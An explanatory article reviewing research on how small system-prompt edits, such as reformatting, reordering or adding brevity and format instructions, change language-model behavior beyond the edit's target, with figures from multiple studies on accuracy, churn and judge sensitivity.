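# How small edits to a system prompt change a language model's behavior elsewhere

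## System prompts and what a non-local effect is

A system prompt is the standing text that a product sends to a language model before the user's messages. It gives the assistant a name and a role, lists the tools it can use, and sets rules for its behavior and the format of its answers. Users seldom see this text. Companies edit it often because rewriting a paragraph is much quicker than retraining a model. They usually intend to change one behavior, but an edit sometimes changes others too. In April 2026, for example, the AI company Anthropic added a line to shorten the answers of Claude Code, its programming assistant, and the line contributed to a drop in the quality of the code.

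### Contents, authors and delivery

According to Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts*, the system prompt for its chat assistant, Claude, supplies current facts, such as the names of the company's models and products, and encourages certain behaviors, such as discussing topics factually. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, quoted a more specific line that Anthropic added to two live prompts on November 19, 2025: if a person is needlessly rude, Claude "doesn't need to apologize" and can insist on kindness. That addition is a *prompt edit*, which means any change to the system prompt, whether a line is added, removed, reworded, reformatted or moved. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that the safety instructions in its chat prompt made the model Claude Opus 5 handle harmful requests better than it did with no system prompt.

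A model's instructions may come from several parties. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) describes a "prompt stack" in which the company that trained the model sets baseline rules at the top, a product's developer adds instructions for that product, and users can add lasting preferences, which rank lowest. None of them can see everything the others wrote. A prompt can also have several authors within one company. *Arbiter* (Mason, 2026) examined the prompts of three coding agents (assistants that write and run code), which ran from 245 to 1,490 lines. Mason inferred from contradictions in the longest prompt that its parts were written by different teams or at different times.

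The model receives the system prompt again with every request. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the interface is stateless, so the product normally sends the whole conversation each time, though a beta feature lets the server store it for a while. Software then joins the system prompt, the earlier turns and the new message into one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), with special markers to show where each speaker begins, and the model continues that sequence. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, gives an example in which the system prompt asks for the style of a pirate and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The model's continuation begins with "Matey" and answers that a human can't eat any.

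In a commercial product, the user's text can be a tiny share of the sequence. Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, intercepted the first request that each of 1,886 releases of five coding agents sent to its model. Their 21-character test message made up less than 0.1% of the request from every agent's latest release. Claude Code's request was 74,078 characters long, including 57,346 characters of tool descriptions and only 9,517 of system prompt in the narrow sense. Mason counted tool descriptions as part of the system prompt and put the prompt of an earlier release at about 78,000 characters, so that figure covers much the same text as the 74,078-character request. Because tool descriptions also contain standing instructions, editing one can change behavior in the same way as editing the system prompt itself.

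### How a prompt differs from program code

Program code can also fail far from the place where someone changed it. *SWE-Hub* (2026), which describes a system for generating programming tasks, includes a class of faults in which call chains or module boundaries separate the symptom from the edit. But a programmer can trace these faults by listing the functions that call the altered one, stopping the program halfway and looking at its state.

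A language model computes each token of its answer from all the text that precedes it, so a line about tone in the system prompt is an input to every figure in a tax calculation. Because of this dependence, Anthropic's servers, which store their processing of the start of a request to save work, can reuse it only when the next request begins with the same text. According to Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages*, appending even one sentence to the system field prevents the servers from reusing the stored work for the system prompt and every message after it.

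Some developers build their prompts from parts. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, found that OpenHands assembles its prompt from ordered section objects and that OpenCode picks one of nine base prompts according to the model's name. This makes the prompts easier to maintain, but the boundaries between parts are in the source code. The model still receives a single sequence, and any section can affect any answer.

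A faulty prompt also doesn't produce an error message. Mason found that Claude Code's prompt required frequent use of a to-do tool in one place and forbade that tool in the instructions for saving code changes. The model still produced output, which favored one instruction or the other. For *Prompts Are Programs Too! Understanding How Developers Build Software Containing Prompts*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2024) interviewed 20 developers, who could not trace a bad answer to a line of the prompt as they would trace a bug to a line of code. Several had added requirements and then found that earlier instructions stopped working; one called it a sudden "deactivation" of the old text. The developers were recalling models from 2024 and before, and Liang and colleagues expected the fragility to matter less as models improved.

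Every word of a prompt can influence every word of the output because of how the model computes, but this doesn't mean that every edit disturbs everything. How much a given word influences the output has to be measured.

### Targeted behavior and non-local effects

The *targeted behavior* of an edit is the behavior its author meant to change. A *non-local effect* is a change the edit causes in any other behavior. For the line about rude users, the targeted behavior is Claude's response to insults. If the line also made Claude slower to apologize to a polite user who had caught a mistake, that would be a non-local effect.

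Whether an effect is local depends on what the edit was meant to change, not on distance within the prompt. For example, shorter answers are a local effect of an edit that asks for brevity but a non-local effect of one that asks for a warmer tone. Non-local effects need not be harmful; an instruction to cite sources might happen to improve arithmetic.

Classifying an effect requires knowing the intention behind the edit, which developers often fail to record. In *Prompting in the Wild*, Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024) studied prompt changes in 243 public software projects and found that only 21.9% of the accompanying commit messages (the notes that programmers attach to a change) mentioned the prompt at all. Most of those were vague notes like "Tweak prompts". Paixão and colleagues, who also searched discussions and linked issues for four open-source agents, found a reason for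 the instruction change itself in 48% of cases. In the remaining cases, an outsider who sees two behaviors change has to guess which change the developer intended.

### Kinds of edit

Some edits keep the meaning of the prompt, such as turning a paragraph into a bulleted list, swapping "do not" for "avoid", or moving a rule from the end to the beginning. Tafreshipour and colleagues sorted 1,463 changes by type, and rephrasing, formatting, spelling corrections and reordering together made up just under a third. These edits add no new instructions, so any resulting change in the answers is unintended, unless the author reworded a rule to get the model to follow it better. *Prompt sensitivity* is the usual term for how much outputs or scores vary under such edits. One common measure is the *spread*, the best score minus the worst across a set of equivalent prompts. If five layouts of one prompt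 score 81, 80, 79, 78 and 72, the spread is 9 points. Trying more layouts can widen the spread but never narrow it, so spreads from sets of different sizes are hard to compare.

Other edits add or remove an instruction. In the same sample, additions were the most common type, at 30.1%, and removals made up 8.8%. Another 25.5% changed the meaning of existing text, which amounts to replacing one instruction with another. These edits target a particular behavior, so a test has to check both whether that behavior changed as planned and whether anything else changed with it.

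Some edits add text that has no bearing on the task. The classification by Tafreshipour and colleagues has no category for them, but they occur in deployed products as well as in experiments, because a line that is relevant to one request may be irrelevant to most others. For example, one tool description in Claude Code, for work that several agents share, is 19,290 characters long, and Paixão and colleagues found it in a request that did not need it.

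### Counting what changed

The ordinary way to test an edit is to run a fixed set of test items under the old prompt and the new one and compare the scores. This can miss most of what happened. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, therefore follow each item separately. An item that goes from wrong to right is a *recovery*, and one that goes from right to wrong is a *regression*. With R recoveries and G regressions,

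net change = R − G  
churn = R + G

The net change is all that the score registers. *Churn* is the number of items whose outcome flipped in either direction.

In an invented test of 100 items, a model gets 70 right under the old prompt. Under the new prompt, it gets 9 of the 30 failures right and 8 of the 70 successes wrong, so the score rises to 71. A developer who looks only at the score may well conclude that the edit did next to nothing, although 17 outcomes changed. The same rise from 70 to 71 could come from any odd number of changed outcomes from 1 to 59.

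Mitra and Mahmud observed almost this case in practice. After an automatic procedure rewrote a prompt for classifying legal hearsay, GPT-4o-mini corrected 8 of its earlier errors on 49 test items but got 9 items wrong that it had previously gotten right. The net loss was one item, although 17 outcomes had changed. This was one of their more extreme results. On multiple-choice questions, only 25 of GPT-4.1 Mini's 393 outcomes changed, with 17 recoveries and 8 regressions.

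Churn by itself does not prove that the edit caused the flips. Models usually choose their tokens with some randomness, so two runs of the same model with the same prompt on the same items can give different results. This is called *run-to-run variation*. Suppose that running the old prompt twice on the 100 invented items flips 12 outcomes. About 12 of the 17 flips after the edit would then be expected from a rerun alone, and only the excess of about 5 is evidence about the edit. Estimating that excess requires running the old prompt more than once.

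An *ablation* removes one part of a prompt and measures what changes. If a prompt has ten rules and performance on a task has dropped, a tester can delete one rule at a time, rerun the task after each deletion and see which deletion restores the score. The result describes that rule's effect only when the other nine are present, and it can vary from run to run.

Many behaviors, such as tact or clarity, can't be checked against an answer key, so testers often use a *model judge*, a language model that grades another model's answers. Judges can score thousands of answers, but they make mistakes. One developer whom Liang and colleagues interviewed blamed the judge for about one failed test in ten. A judge also has a prompt, so editing its grading instructions can change the scores even when the graded answers stay the same.

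### How long deployed prompts are, and how often they change

The widest survey of system prompt texts is *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026), which merged four public collections into a corpus of 407 prompts from 62 vendors. Prompts for chat assistants averaged 5,630 words, those for coding agents 3,878, and short prompts for narrow or embedded uses 1,368. The variation in length within nearly every type was larger than that type's average. A simple classifier assigned about 58% of the words to tools and procedures and about 5% to safety policy, but these shares are rough because it was right on 35 of 48 sample passages.

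The bigger doubt is where the texts came from. Anthropic had published 31 of the files, but people had extracted or reconstructed the other 376, and nobody can confirm that those are complete. Patsakis and colleagues were able to compare official and leaked versions of five Claude prompts. The official versions averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215, with most of the extra length in tool instructions. A gap of this kind is plausible because, according to its documentation, Anthropic publishes only one version of the core prompt for current models, which is used in some chats with web search turned off.

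A new line is therefore usually added to a long prompt, often one that already favors both brevity and thoroughness. Patsakis and colleagues found wording for each in 286 of the 407 files. The two may apply to different situations, so the count does not show that they conflict. Still, when an author adds "be concise" to such a prompt, other lines already affect how long the model's responses are.

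The official archive is the safer guide to the pace of revision. It contains 12 dated prompts for the Sonnet line of Claude models, from July 2024 to May 2026. Each revision added or removed an average of 1,319 words, counting a replaced word twice, for a net growth of 362. Leaked versions of Claude's prompts suggest more than ten times that turnover, which Patsakis and colleagues attribute to unreliable leaks rather than real changes in the product. Even the official revisions are substantial, and some coincide with a new model, so they reveal little about the effect of a single line.

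Small edits are easier to see in the coding agents, which have new releases far more often. Paixão and colleagues compared 1,867 pairs of consecutive releases and found that the instructions or tools had changed in 544 of them (29%). In those pairs, the median edit was between 0.6% and 2.0% of the request, depending on the agent. One percent of Claude Code's latest request is about 740 characters, or one paragraph. Claude Code's rule on code comments changed five times in the releases from February 2025 to August 2026. It started as a ban on comments unless the user asked for them and ended as an instruction to match the density of comments already in the code.

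## Experiments that change only formatting, wording or order

Edits that change only punctuation, wording or order add no new instructions, so they are the simplest way to test whether prompts have side effects. Since at least 2021, researchers have run such tests by writing many versions of one prompt, trying each on the same questions and comparing the scores. In early experiments, a change as small as removing two colons could turn near-total failure into success. Later experiments traced much of the variation to how researchers had graded the answers, but found that a smaller effect remains, which average scores tend to hide.

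### Equivalent formats

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment that later studies usually build on. Each prompt contained an instruction, one or five worked examples, and a question. The researchers changed only the layout of the examples and the question, keeping the instruction, the examples and their order the same.

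A small grammar determines which layouts count as equivalent. Its basic unit is a field, which has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. A connecting string, such as a line break or two vertical bars, joins the fields. Lists also have a numbering style, such as letters or Roman numerals, and a wrapper, such as (A) or [A]. Two formats are equivalent if they arrange the same fields with the same descriptors, even if their separators, connecting strings, numbering or capitalization differ. Other rules exclude layouts that nobody would write, such as one with a line break inside every field but none between fields. The grammar never replaces a word with a synonym, so equivalent formats have strictly the same meaning.

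Sclar and colleagues measured sensitivity by the spread in accuracy between the best and worst of a set of equivalent formats. Running every format on every question would take a lot of computation, so they wrote a search program called FormatSpread that tests formats on small batches of questions. For each format, the program keeps a probability distribution over its likely accuracy. It draws a random value from each distribution, runs the next batch on the format with the highest draw, and updates that format's distribution with the result. Promising formats therefore get more questions, and poor ones soon stop getting any. The program uses half its evaluations to find the best format this way and the other half to find the worst by following the lowest draws. With 51,200 evaluations, it came within 1 point of the true spread, while dividing the questions equally among the formats came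 within 4.

The experiment covered 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. With ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 accuracy points across models and numbers of examples. The maximum for LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, was 76 points. A search over 320 formats gave a median spread of 17.1 points for the larger LLaMA-2-70B and 6.4 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5. These medians are not comparable with the 7.5 because the search covered more formats.

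One of the worst cases came from the smallest LLaMA-2 model, with 7 billion parameters. Its task was to say whether a passage involved a stereotype about gender, profession, race or religion. With this format, it got 4.3% of the answers right:

```
passage:{text}
answer:{text}
```

With this one, it got 82.6% right:

```
passage {text}
answer {text}
```

Random guessing among four labels would be right about a quarter of the time. At 4.3% accuracy, the model ranked a wrong label above the right one almost every time, so the colons seem to have pushed it toward particular labels.

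Most small changes had far less effect, even on models from 2023. Sclar and colleagues also altered one formatting element at a time and graded the results in two ways. When they checked which of the allowed answers the model assigned the highest probability (*probability ranking*), 11% of single changes moved accuracy by 5 points or more. When they used the stricter test of whether the model's text began with the expected answer (*exact prefix matching*), 24% did.

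The larger effects were hard to predict. Two small format changes in a row moved accuracy steadily up or steadily down in about a third of the sequences tested, which is what random shuffling would produce. This would happen more often if accuracy changed smoothly from one format to the next. A developer therefore can't expect to find a good layout by making one small improvement after another. A layout that suits one model may also not suit another. When one of LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least 2 points in one format, it trailed by at least 2 points in a second format 14% of the time.

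### The order of examples and instructions

The order of examples in a prompt can matter as much as punctuation. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) tested OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 models on all 24 possible orders of four labeled examples. When the models classified film reviews as positive or negative, some orders produced over 85% accuracy and others about 50%, no better than chance. With most of the failing orders, the model gave nearly every review the same label.

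An order that worked well for one model could work badly for another in the same family. One order scored 88.7% with the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% with the next size down. On some tasks, scores varied less with larger models. On the film reviews, the standard deviation of the scores fell from 10.8 points for the largest GPT-2 to 0.6 for the largest GPT-3. But the largest GPT-3 still had a standard deviation of 7.3 points when telling subjective sentences from objective ones.

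Newer models vary less when their examples are reordered. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, along with GPT-5-nano, the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5 family. For each task they drew ten sets of examples and put each set in ten random orders. Scores had an average standard deviation of 2.0 points when a set was reordered and 2.3 points when different examples were swapped in. For GPT-5-nano, the figure for reordering was 2.3 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of 2 points across ten orders means a gap of about 6 points between the best and the worst. Some of that gap is probably run-to-run variation, which the measure does not subtract.

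Li and colleagues also tested whether a good order of examples carries over from one task to another. When they used the order that worked best on one set of mathematics problems for a different set, it did about as well as a random order. A team that tunes the order of its examples on one task therefore shouldn't expect a gain on the next.

A deployed system prompt is mostly instructions and tool descriptions, so people who write one have more reason to care about the order of instructions. *Order Matters* (2025), a separate study with the same short title as the previous one, examined prompts that impose several constraints at once and concluded that the order of the constraints has an essential effect on performance.

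*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a case that shows how difficult it is to isolate the effect of order. An agent kept timing out on four test cases because it tried to open files in a setting with no file access. An automatic prompt optimizer added a plain instruction not to use the file tools when they were unavailable, placing it below an emphatic instruction to read a reference file first. This fixed two of the four cases. The second attempt both moved the new instruction to the top of the section and reworded it to say that it overrode any instruction to retrieve files. All four cases then passed.

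According to the paper, the first failure occurred because the agent began the tool call before it reached the override. This can't be literally true, because a model processes the whole prompt before it writes anything. The second attempt changed both position and wording, so either change could have fixed the remaining two cases.

### System prompt or user message

In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) compared putting information in the system prompt with putting it in the user's message, using six commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They told each model the user's demographic group in one place or the other and asked it to describe each of 50 groups in 200 words. A sentiment classifier then scored how negative each description was.

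For each described group, Neumann and colleagues subtracted the least negative score from the most negative one across all audiences, then averaged these gaps. A large average means that the model describes the same people very differently depending on whom it is told it is addressing. In five of the six models, the average was higher when the audience's identity was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. The increase ranged from 0.06 for Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B to 0.34 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while GPT-4o mini showed almost no difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo" when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, but that they draw on ideas from both left and right when the user's message did.

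The models also ranked four cases by priority in 40 scenarios, such as choosing who should receive an organ transplant. Again in five of the six models, the rankings differed more from those under a neutral prompt when the system prompt named the user's identity than when the user's message did.

But the two conditions differed in wording as well as placement. The user's message was only "I am" followed by the identity. The system prompt was "You are talking to" followed by the identity, plus an instruction to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity". That instruction could produce partisan descriptions by itself, so the experiment measures the combined effect of placement and wording.

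In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) made a cleaner comparison by putting the same block of rules in either place. The models were Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open Qwen models with 27 and 35 billion parameters. Eliav gave each model 10 to 160 rules for writing a short essay, such as a word count, a required first word or a list of forbidden words, and a program checked whether the essay followed each rule.

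With 160 rules, moving the block from the system prompt to the user's message changed the share of rules that the models followed by these amounts:

| Model | Change in rules followed |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +6.6 points |
| Qwen 35B | +5.1 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | no reliable difference |
| Qwen 27B | −1.8 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −8.7 points |

Since the text was the same in both places, its position must have caused these differences. Which position works better depends on the model, so a team that switches models can't assume the same one will still be better.

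### The objection that rigid grading exaggerates the effect

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) raised the main objection to research on prompt sensitivity. They suspected that the grading caused the apparent failures, because developers train chat models on tasks written in many different templates, and it would be odd for a small change in phrasing to make those models fail.

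Conventional benchmarks grade in one of two ways. In the first, a program searches the model's text for an answer in a fixed pattern. A correct answer phrased differently gets no credit, and a new template can easily change the phrasing. In the second, the model writes nothing, and the program compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options. These probabilities are a poor guide when the model would naturally have begun with a sentence, because each bare letter, such as "B" or "C", then has only a tiny probability of being the next word.

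To test the idea, Hua and colleagues wrote 12 templates that differed in the wording of the instruction, the labels on the options and the way they requested an answer. They ran seven models on six benchmarks. Four of the models were open, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the others were GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They graded the responses by conventional methods where these were available. They also gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and used it to judge whether the response matched the correct answer.

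The contrast was greatest for Gemma-2, an open model from Google, on the school science questions of ARC-Challenge. When a program compared the probabilities of the options, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the model judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The ranking of the four open models also became more stable across templates. The average correlation between the rankings from two templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

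Two checks support this explanation. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the conventional grader could already recognize equivalent expressions, and its results were about as stable as the judge's. Hua and colleagues also regraded ARC-Challenge using GPT-4o mini as the judge, and the standard deviations barely changed for six of the seven models. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose standard deviation was 2 points when it graded its own answers and half a point when GPT-4o mini graded them.

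The objection applies to the 2023 experiment, since Sclar and colleagues used both probability ranking and text matching, and large effects were about twice as common under exact matching as under ranking. But Hua and colleagues did not rerun that experiment. They tested newer models and changed wording and option labels, whereas Sclar and colleagues had changed the punctuation around worked examples. The finding for Gemma-2 is solid because the model and templates were the same under both graders, but we still don't know how much of LLaMA-2's sensitivity came from the scoring.

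Mehta (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Format Sensitivity Index* by counting the answers that the grading program could not read. The index, which is the spread across five prompt templates, averaged 2.4 points over seven question-answering tasks for Qwen-2.5-72B, 22.1 for Mistral-7B, 55.4 for Gemma-2-9B and 76.3 for Phi-4. Unreadable answers explained most of the differences. Under one template, Phi-4 usually put its answer in a code block, and the program could read only 2.8% of its output.

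These figures overstate the effect of formatting alone, because some templates also contained substantive instructions, such as to answer in JSON (a machine-readable data format) or to reason before answering. Mehta also limited each answer to 24 tokens, which left little room for reasoning. The study shows how much the choice of grader matters, but it reveals little about the models of 2026 because the four it tested date from 2024.

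An answer that software can't extract can be a real failure in a product, even though it may be only an artifact in a benchmark. If a company's software extracts the model's answers as strictly as Mehta's program did, an edit that makes the model add a code block will break the product even when every answer is correct.

### Changed answers behind a stable average

Individual answers can switch between right and wrong even when the standard deviation of the overall score is only half a point, and this happened in Hua and colleagues' data. To check the model judge, they had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Gemma-2 answered the multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4.1 mini answered the others. The graders marked an answer correct if it matched the answer key, regardless of phrasing.

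| Benchmark | Same result under all 12 templates | Questions whose result changed |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 88% | 6 of 50 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 86% | 7 of 50 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 80% | 10 of 50 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 68% | 16 of 50 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 66% | 17 of 50 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 52% | 24 of 50 |
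| All six | 73% | 80 of 300 |

Hua and colleagues present these figures as evidence that templates have minimal impact on correctness. That is fair for average scores, but for more than a quarter of the questions, and nearly half of those from GPQA, the answer was right with at least one template and wrong with at least one other. Even on ARC-Challenge, where Gemma-2's average was steady, the result changed for 7 of the 50 questions.

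An ordinary prompt edit replaces one version with another, and two versions will disagree on fewer questions than all 12 templates do together. The table can be used to estimate a range for how many. If a model answers a question correctly under k of the 12 templates, then k × (12 − k) of the 66 possible pairs of templates disagree on that question. When any pair disagrees, this number is between 11 (17% of the pairs) and 36 (55%). Since 27% of the questions had some disagreement, switching between two templates at random would change whether the model answers correctly on between 4% and 15% of all questions. For GPQA, the range is 8% to 26%.

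Random sampling explains little of this variation, because the models always chose the most probable next token. When models do sample, rerunning an identical prompt often produces different answers. Mehta ran each prompt five times and got more than one distinct answer in 42% of the combinations of model, task, template and question.

### Model judges are sensitive to wording too

The verdicts of model judges also depend on the wording of their prompts. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave each of 25 judges two instructions with the same meaning, such as "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." and "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO." They also repeated each instruction unchanged to see how often the judge agreed with itself. They calculated the effect of rewording by subtracting the agreement between the two wordings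 from the agreement between identical repeats.

This subtraction removes the judge's run-to-run variation, which the studies of example order and templates did not do. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same verdict on factual statements every time when the instruction was identical but only 95.6% of the time when the wording changed, so rewording lowered its agreement by 4.4 percentage points.

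Across the judges whose repeated runs were steady enough, the average drop was 18.1 points for rating the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, 5.7 points for judging facts, 4.5 points for choosing the better of two responses and 3.4 points for choosing the more relevant of two passages. Bellibatlu and colleagues treated anything under 2 points as too small to matter in practice. After allowing for the similarity between models from the same company, they could establish a drop above that threshold only for facts and coherence.

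Much of the problem with coherence comes from the five-point scale, which leaves more room for a judge's ratings to differ. Most of the differences were a single point. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the ratings to high or low, the drop shrank from 18.1 to 7.4 points.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) tested GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini as judges. Each model compared each pair of answers 20 times under each of two equivalent prompts. The majority verdict changed between the two prompts in a quarter of the cases. The test covered only ten questions. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, so the rate would probably be lower for pairs with a clear winner.

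These results don't overturn the finding about Gemma-2. Hua and colleagues used the same grading instructions for all 12 templates and gave the judge the correct answers, and its verdicts closely matched those of the human graders. Judges' sensitivity is a bigger concern when they grade qualities such as coherence or tone, which have no answer key.

### Results for models from 2026

Eliav's experiments are the best evidence on how recent models respond to formatting. Besides moving the block of rules, Eliav presented it in four layouts: plain text, Markdown (which marks headings and bullet points with symbols), flowing prose and a table. Only the layout differed, and a program rather than a model checked the essays.

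Switching between plain text and Markdown changed the share of rules that Claude Sonnet 5 followed by at most 1.2 percentage points, and the share that Claude Haiku 4.5 followed by at most 2.1. Qwen 35B did better with plain text at most rule counts, and the advantage reached 4.8 points with 160 rules. The number of rules mattered far more than their layout. With 80 rules, every model broke at least one rule in 98% or more of its essays, whichever layout Eliav used.

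Layout had little effect except on Gemini 3.5 Flash. With 40 rules, the share that Gemini followed was 18.1 percentage points lower when the rules were in prose than in plain text, while the other four models changed by less than a point. Many of the affected responses contained no essay, only a fragment of what looked like the model's private check of the rules. Averaging over the five models would have made this failure look like a modest effect of formatting.

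In a second experiment, Eliav changed the layout of a long reference document about a fictional world and had models answer questions about it. Up to a nominal length of 64,000 tokens, the models recalled 98% to 100% of the facts in every layout. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 recalled only 38% from plain text but 82% to 87% from the other three layouts. Claude Sonnet 5 did better with plain text than with Markdown at the longest setting, recalling 87% and 67% of the facts respectively.

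Length could explain part of Sonnet's result, because Markdown symbols add tokens. At the longest setting, the plain version was about 374,000 tokens and the Markdown version about 471,000. But the table version was even longer, at 512,000 tokens, and Sonnet recalled 82% of the facts from it, so the layout must also have had some effect.

For these models, formatting usually matters little in short and moderate prompts, though it occasionally causes large failures, which depend on the model. There is little evidence on the largest commercial systems. Neither Eliav nor Li and colleagues tested a full-size GPT-5 or any later OpenAI model, and Eliav's paper, from July 2026, does not cover models released after that.

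### Behavior that accuracy does not measure

Nearly all of these experiments score the model on the task the prompt sets. Sclar et al. note that spread could also be calculated for the length, formality or toxicity of a model's answers, but they measured accuracy, as did Lu et al., Li et al., Hua et al. and Mehta et al. If a new layout made a model ruder or quicker to refuse but left accuracy unchanged, their scores would not show it.

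Two of the experiments also measured other behavior, and both found changes. In the comparison by Neumann and colleagues, models described social groups differently, although an added instruction may be the cause. Eliav's test with the long document also included questions about facts that the document never stated and questions that assumed a false statement. The models never invented an answer to the first kind in 5,760 attempts, and they accepted a false statement in at most 8.3% of cases under any combination of model, length and layout.

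Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 90% of the questions with a false premise when the document reached 128,000 tokens, compared with none at 2,000. Layout also affected how often models refused. With the longest documents, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash refused more often when the text was in Markdown or prose than when it was in plain text or a table, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen 27B showed the opposite pattern. Refusals also account for much of Sonnet's apparent trouble in recalling facts from Markdown. At the longest document length, three quarters of its incorrect answers were statements that it lacked the information, not wrong facts. Accuracy scores count both as errors, though they are quite different for a user.

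These experiments also change more text than an ordinary edit does. Sclar and colleagues reformatted every example and the question, and Eliav reformatted the entire set of rules or the entire document. A product team is more likely to turn a single paragraph of a long system prompt into a list. To find out whether that edit affects behavior elsewhere, an experimenter would have to reformat only one part of the prompt, such as the rules about citations, and then test the model on requests that need no citations.

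## Experiments where a format or length instruction lowers accuracy

Instructions such as "answer briefly" or "reply in JSON" can lower a model's accuracy, though teams often expect them to change only how the answer looks. Several groups have tested this by adding such an instruction and scoring something it doesn't mention, usually whether the answer is correct, so any loss of accuracy is a non-local effect. The losses ranged from nothing to more than half of a model's correct answers, depending on the task and on how much reasoning the model could do before giving its answer.

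### Instructions to be brief

The test closest to an ordinary prompt edit comes from Giskard, a company that tests AI systems. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models questions based on false stories, many of them from satirical websites. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if a certain party won the elections. A good answer would reject the story or at least express doubt.

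Each model received either a neutral system prompt or one that asked for a short answer. In one pair, the neutral prompt said the task was to answer the user's questions, and the concise prompt added little more than the word "briefly". The test set had 430 cases with neutral prompts and 446 with concise ones, in English, French and Spanish. Three model judges voted on whether each answer presented the false story as fact.

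The concise prompts made models worse at resisting misinformation. The difference was statistically significant for 11 of the 17 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the largest drop was 20%. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B were among the six models with no clear effect.

In Giskard's own account of the results, *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, Dora (2025) suggests that a proper rebuttal needs space because the model has to point out the false premise, explain the error and supply the correct information. This is plausible, but Giskard did not test it, and a rebuttal can be as short as "that story is false." A request for brevity may also push the model toward the kind of answer the question implies, in this case the name of a country.

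All 17 models dated from early 2025 or earlier, and none of them reasoned at length before answering. Newer models may behave differently, although the length limit that worsened Claude Code's performance in April 2026 suggests that they can also be affected.

### The cost of asking for a format

Many products ask models for answers in a fixed format so that other software can read them. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured how much this lowers performance for JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX (a markup language for scientific documents). The researchers tested six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and four closed models, which companies offer only through an online interface. The tasks were 500 competition math problems, 198 graduate-level science questions, 500 logic puzzles and 500 writing assignments.

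A product can get a model to follow a format in two ways, and Lee and colleagues wanted to know which one lowers accuracy. The first is to ask for the format in the prompt. The second, *constrained decoding*, enforces it as the model writes by ruling out, at each step, the tokens that would break the format. For example, the model can't write a sentence where JSON requires a bracket.

Lee and colleagues tested each model with no format instruction, with the instruction, and with the instruction plus constrained decoding. For the open models, adding the instruction lowered accuracy on math, science and logic by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and adding constrained decoding lowered it by another 1.6. Of 72 combinations of open model, task and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect, and in 36 of those the effect already appeared with the instruction alone.

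The next table gives each model's average over the three reasoning tasks, all four formats and three versions of the instruction.

| Model | Accuracy when answering freely | Change with format instruction | Change with instruction and enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
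| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

Three of the four closed models lost no accuracy on average when the format was only requested, so a format instruction does not always lower accuracy. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast did better on logic puzzles, by up to 13.5 points. Lee and colleagues read a sample of those puzzles and found that most of the mistakes in the free answers were real reasoning errors. The required fields seemed to help the models work through the clues in order.

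Nobody outside the companies knows why these models resist the effect. Their developers may have trained them on formatted output, or their training may be better in general. Lee and colleagues tested only four closed models, none of them a company's largest, so the result may not hold for every commercial system.

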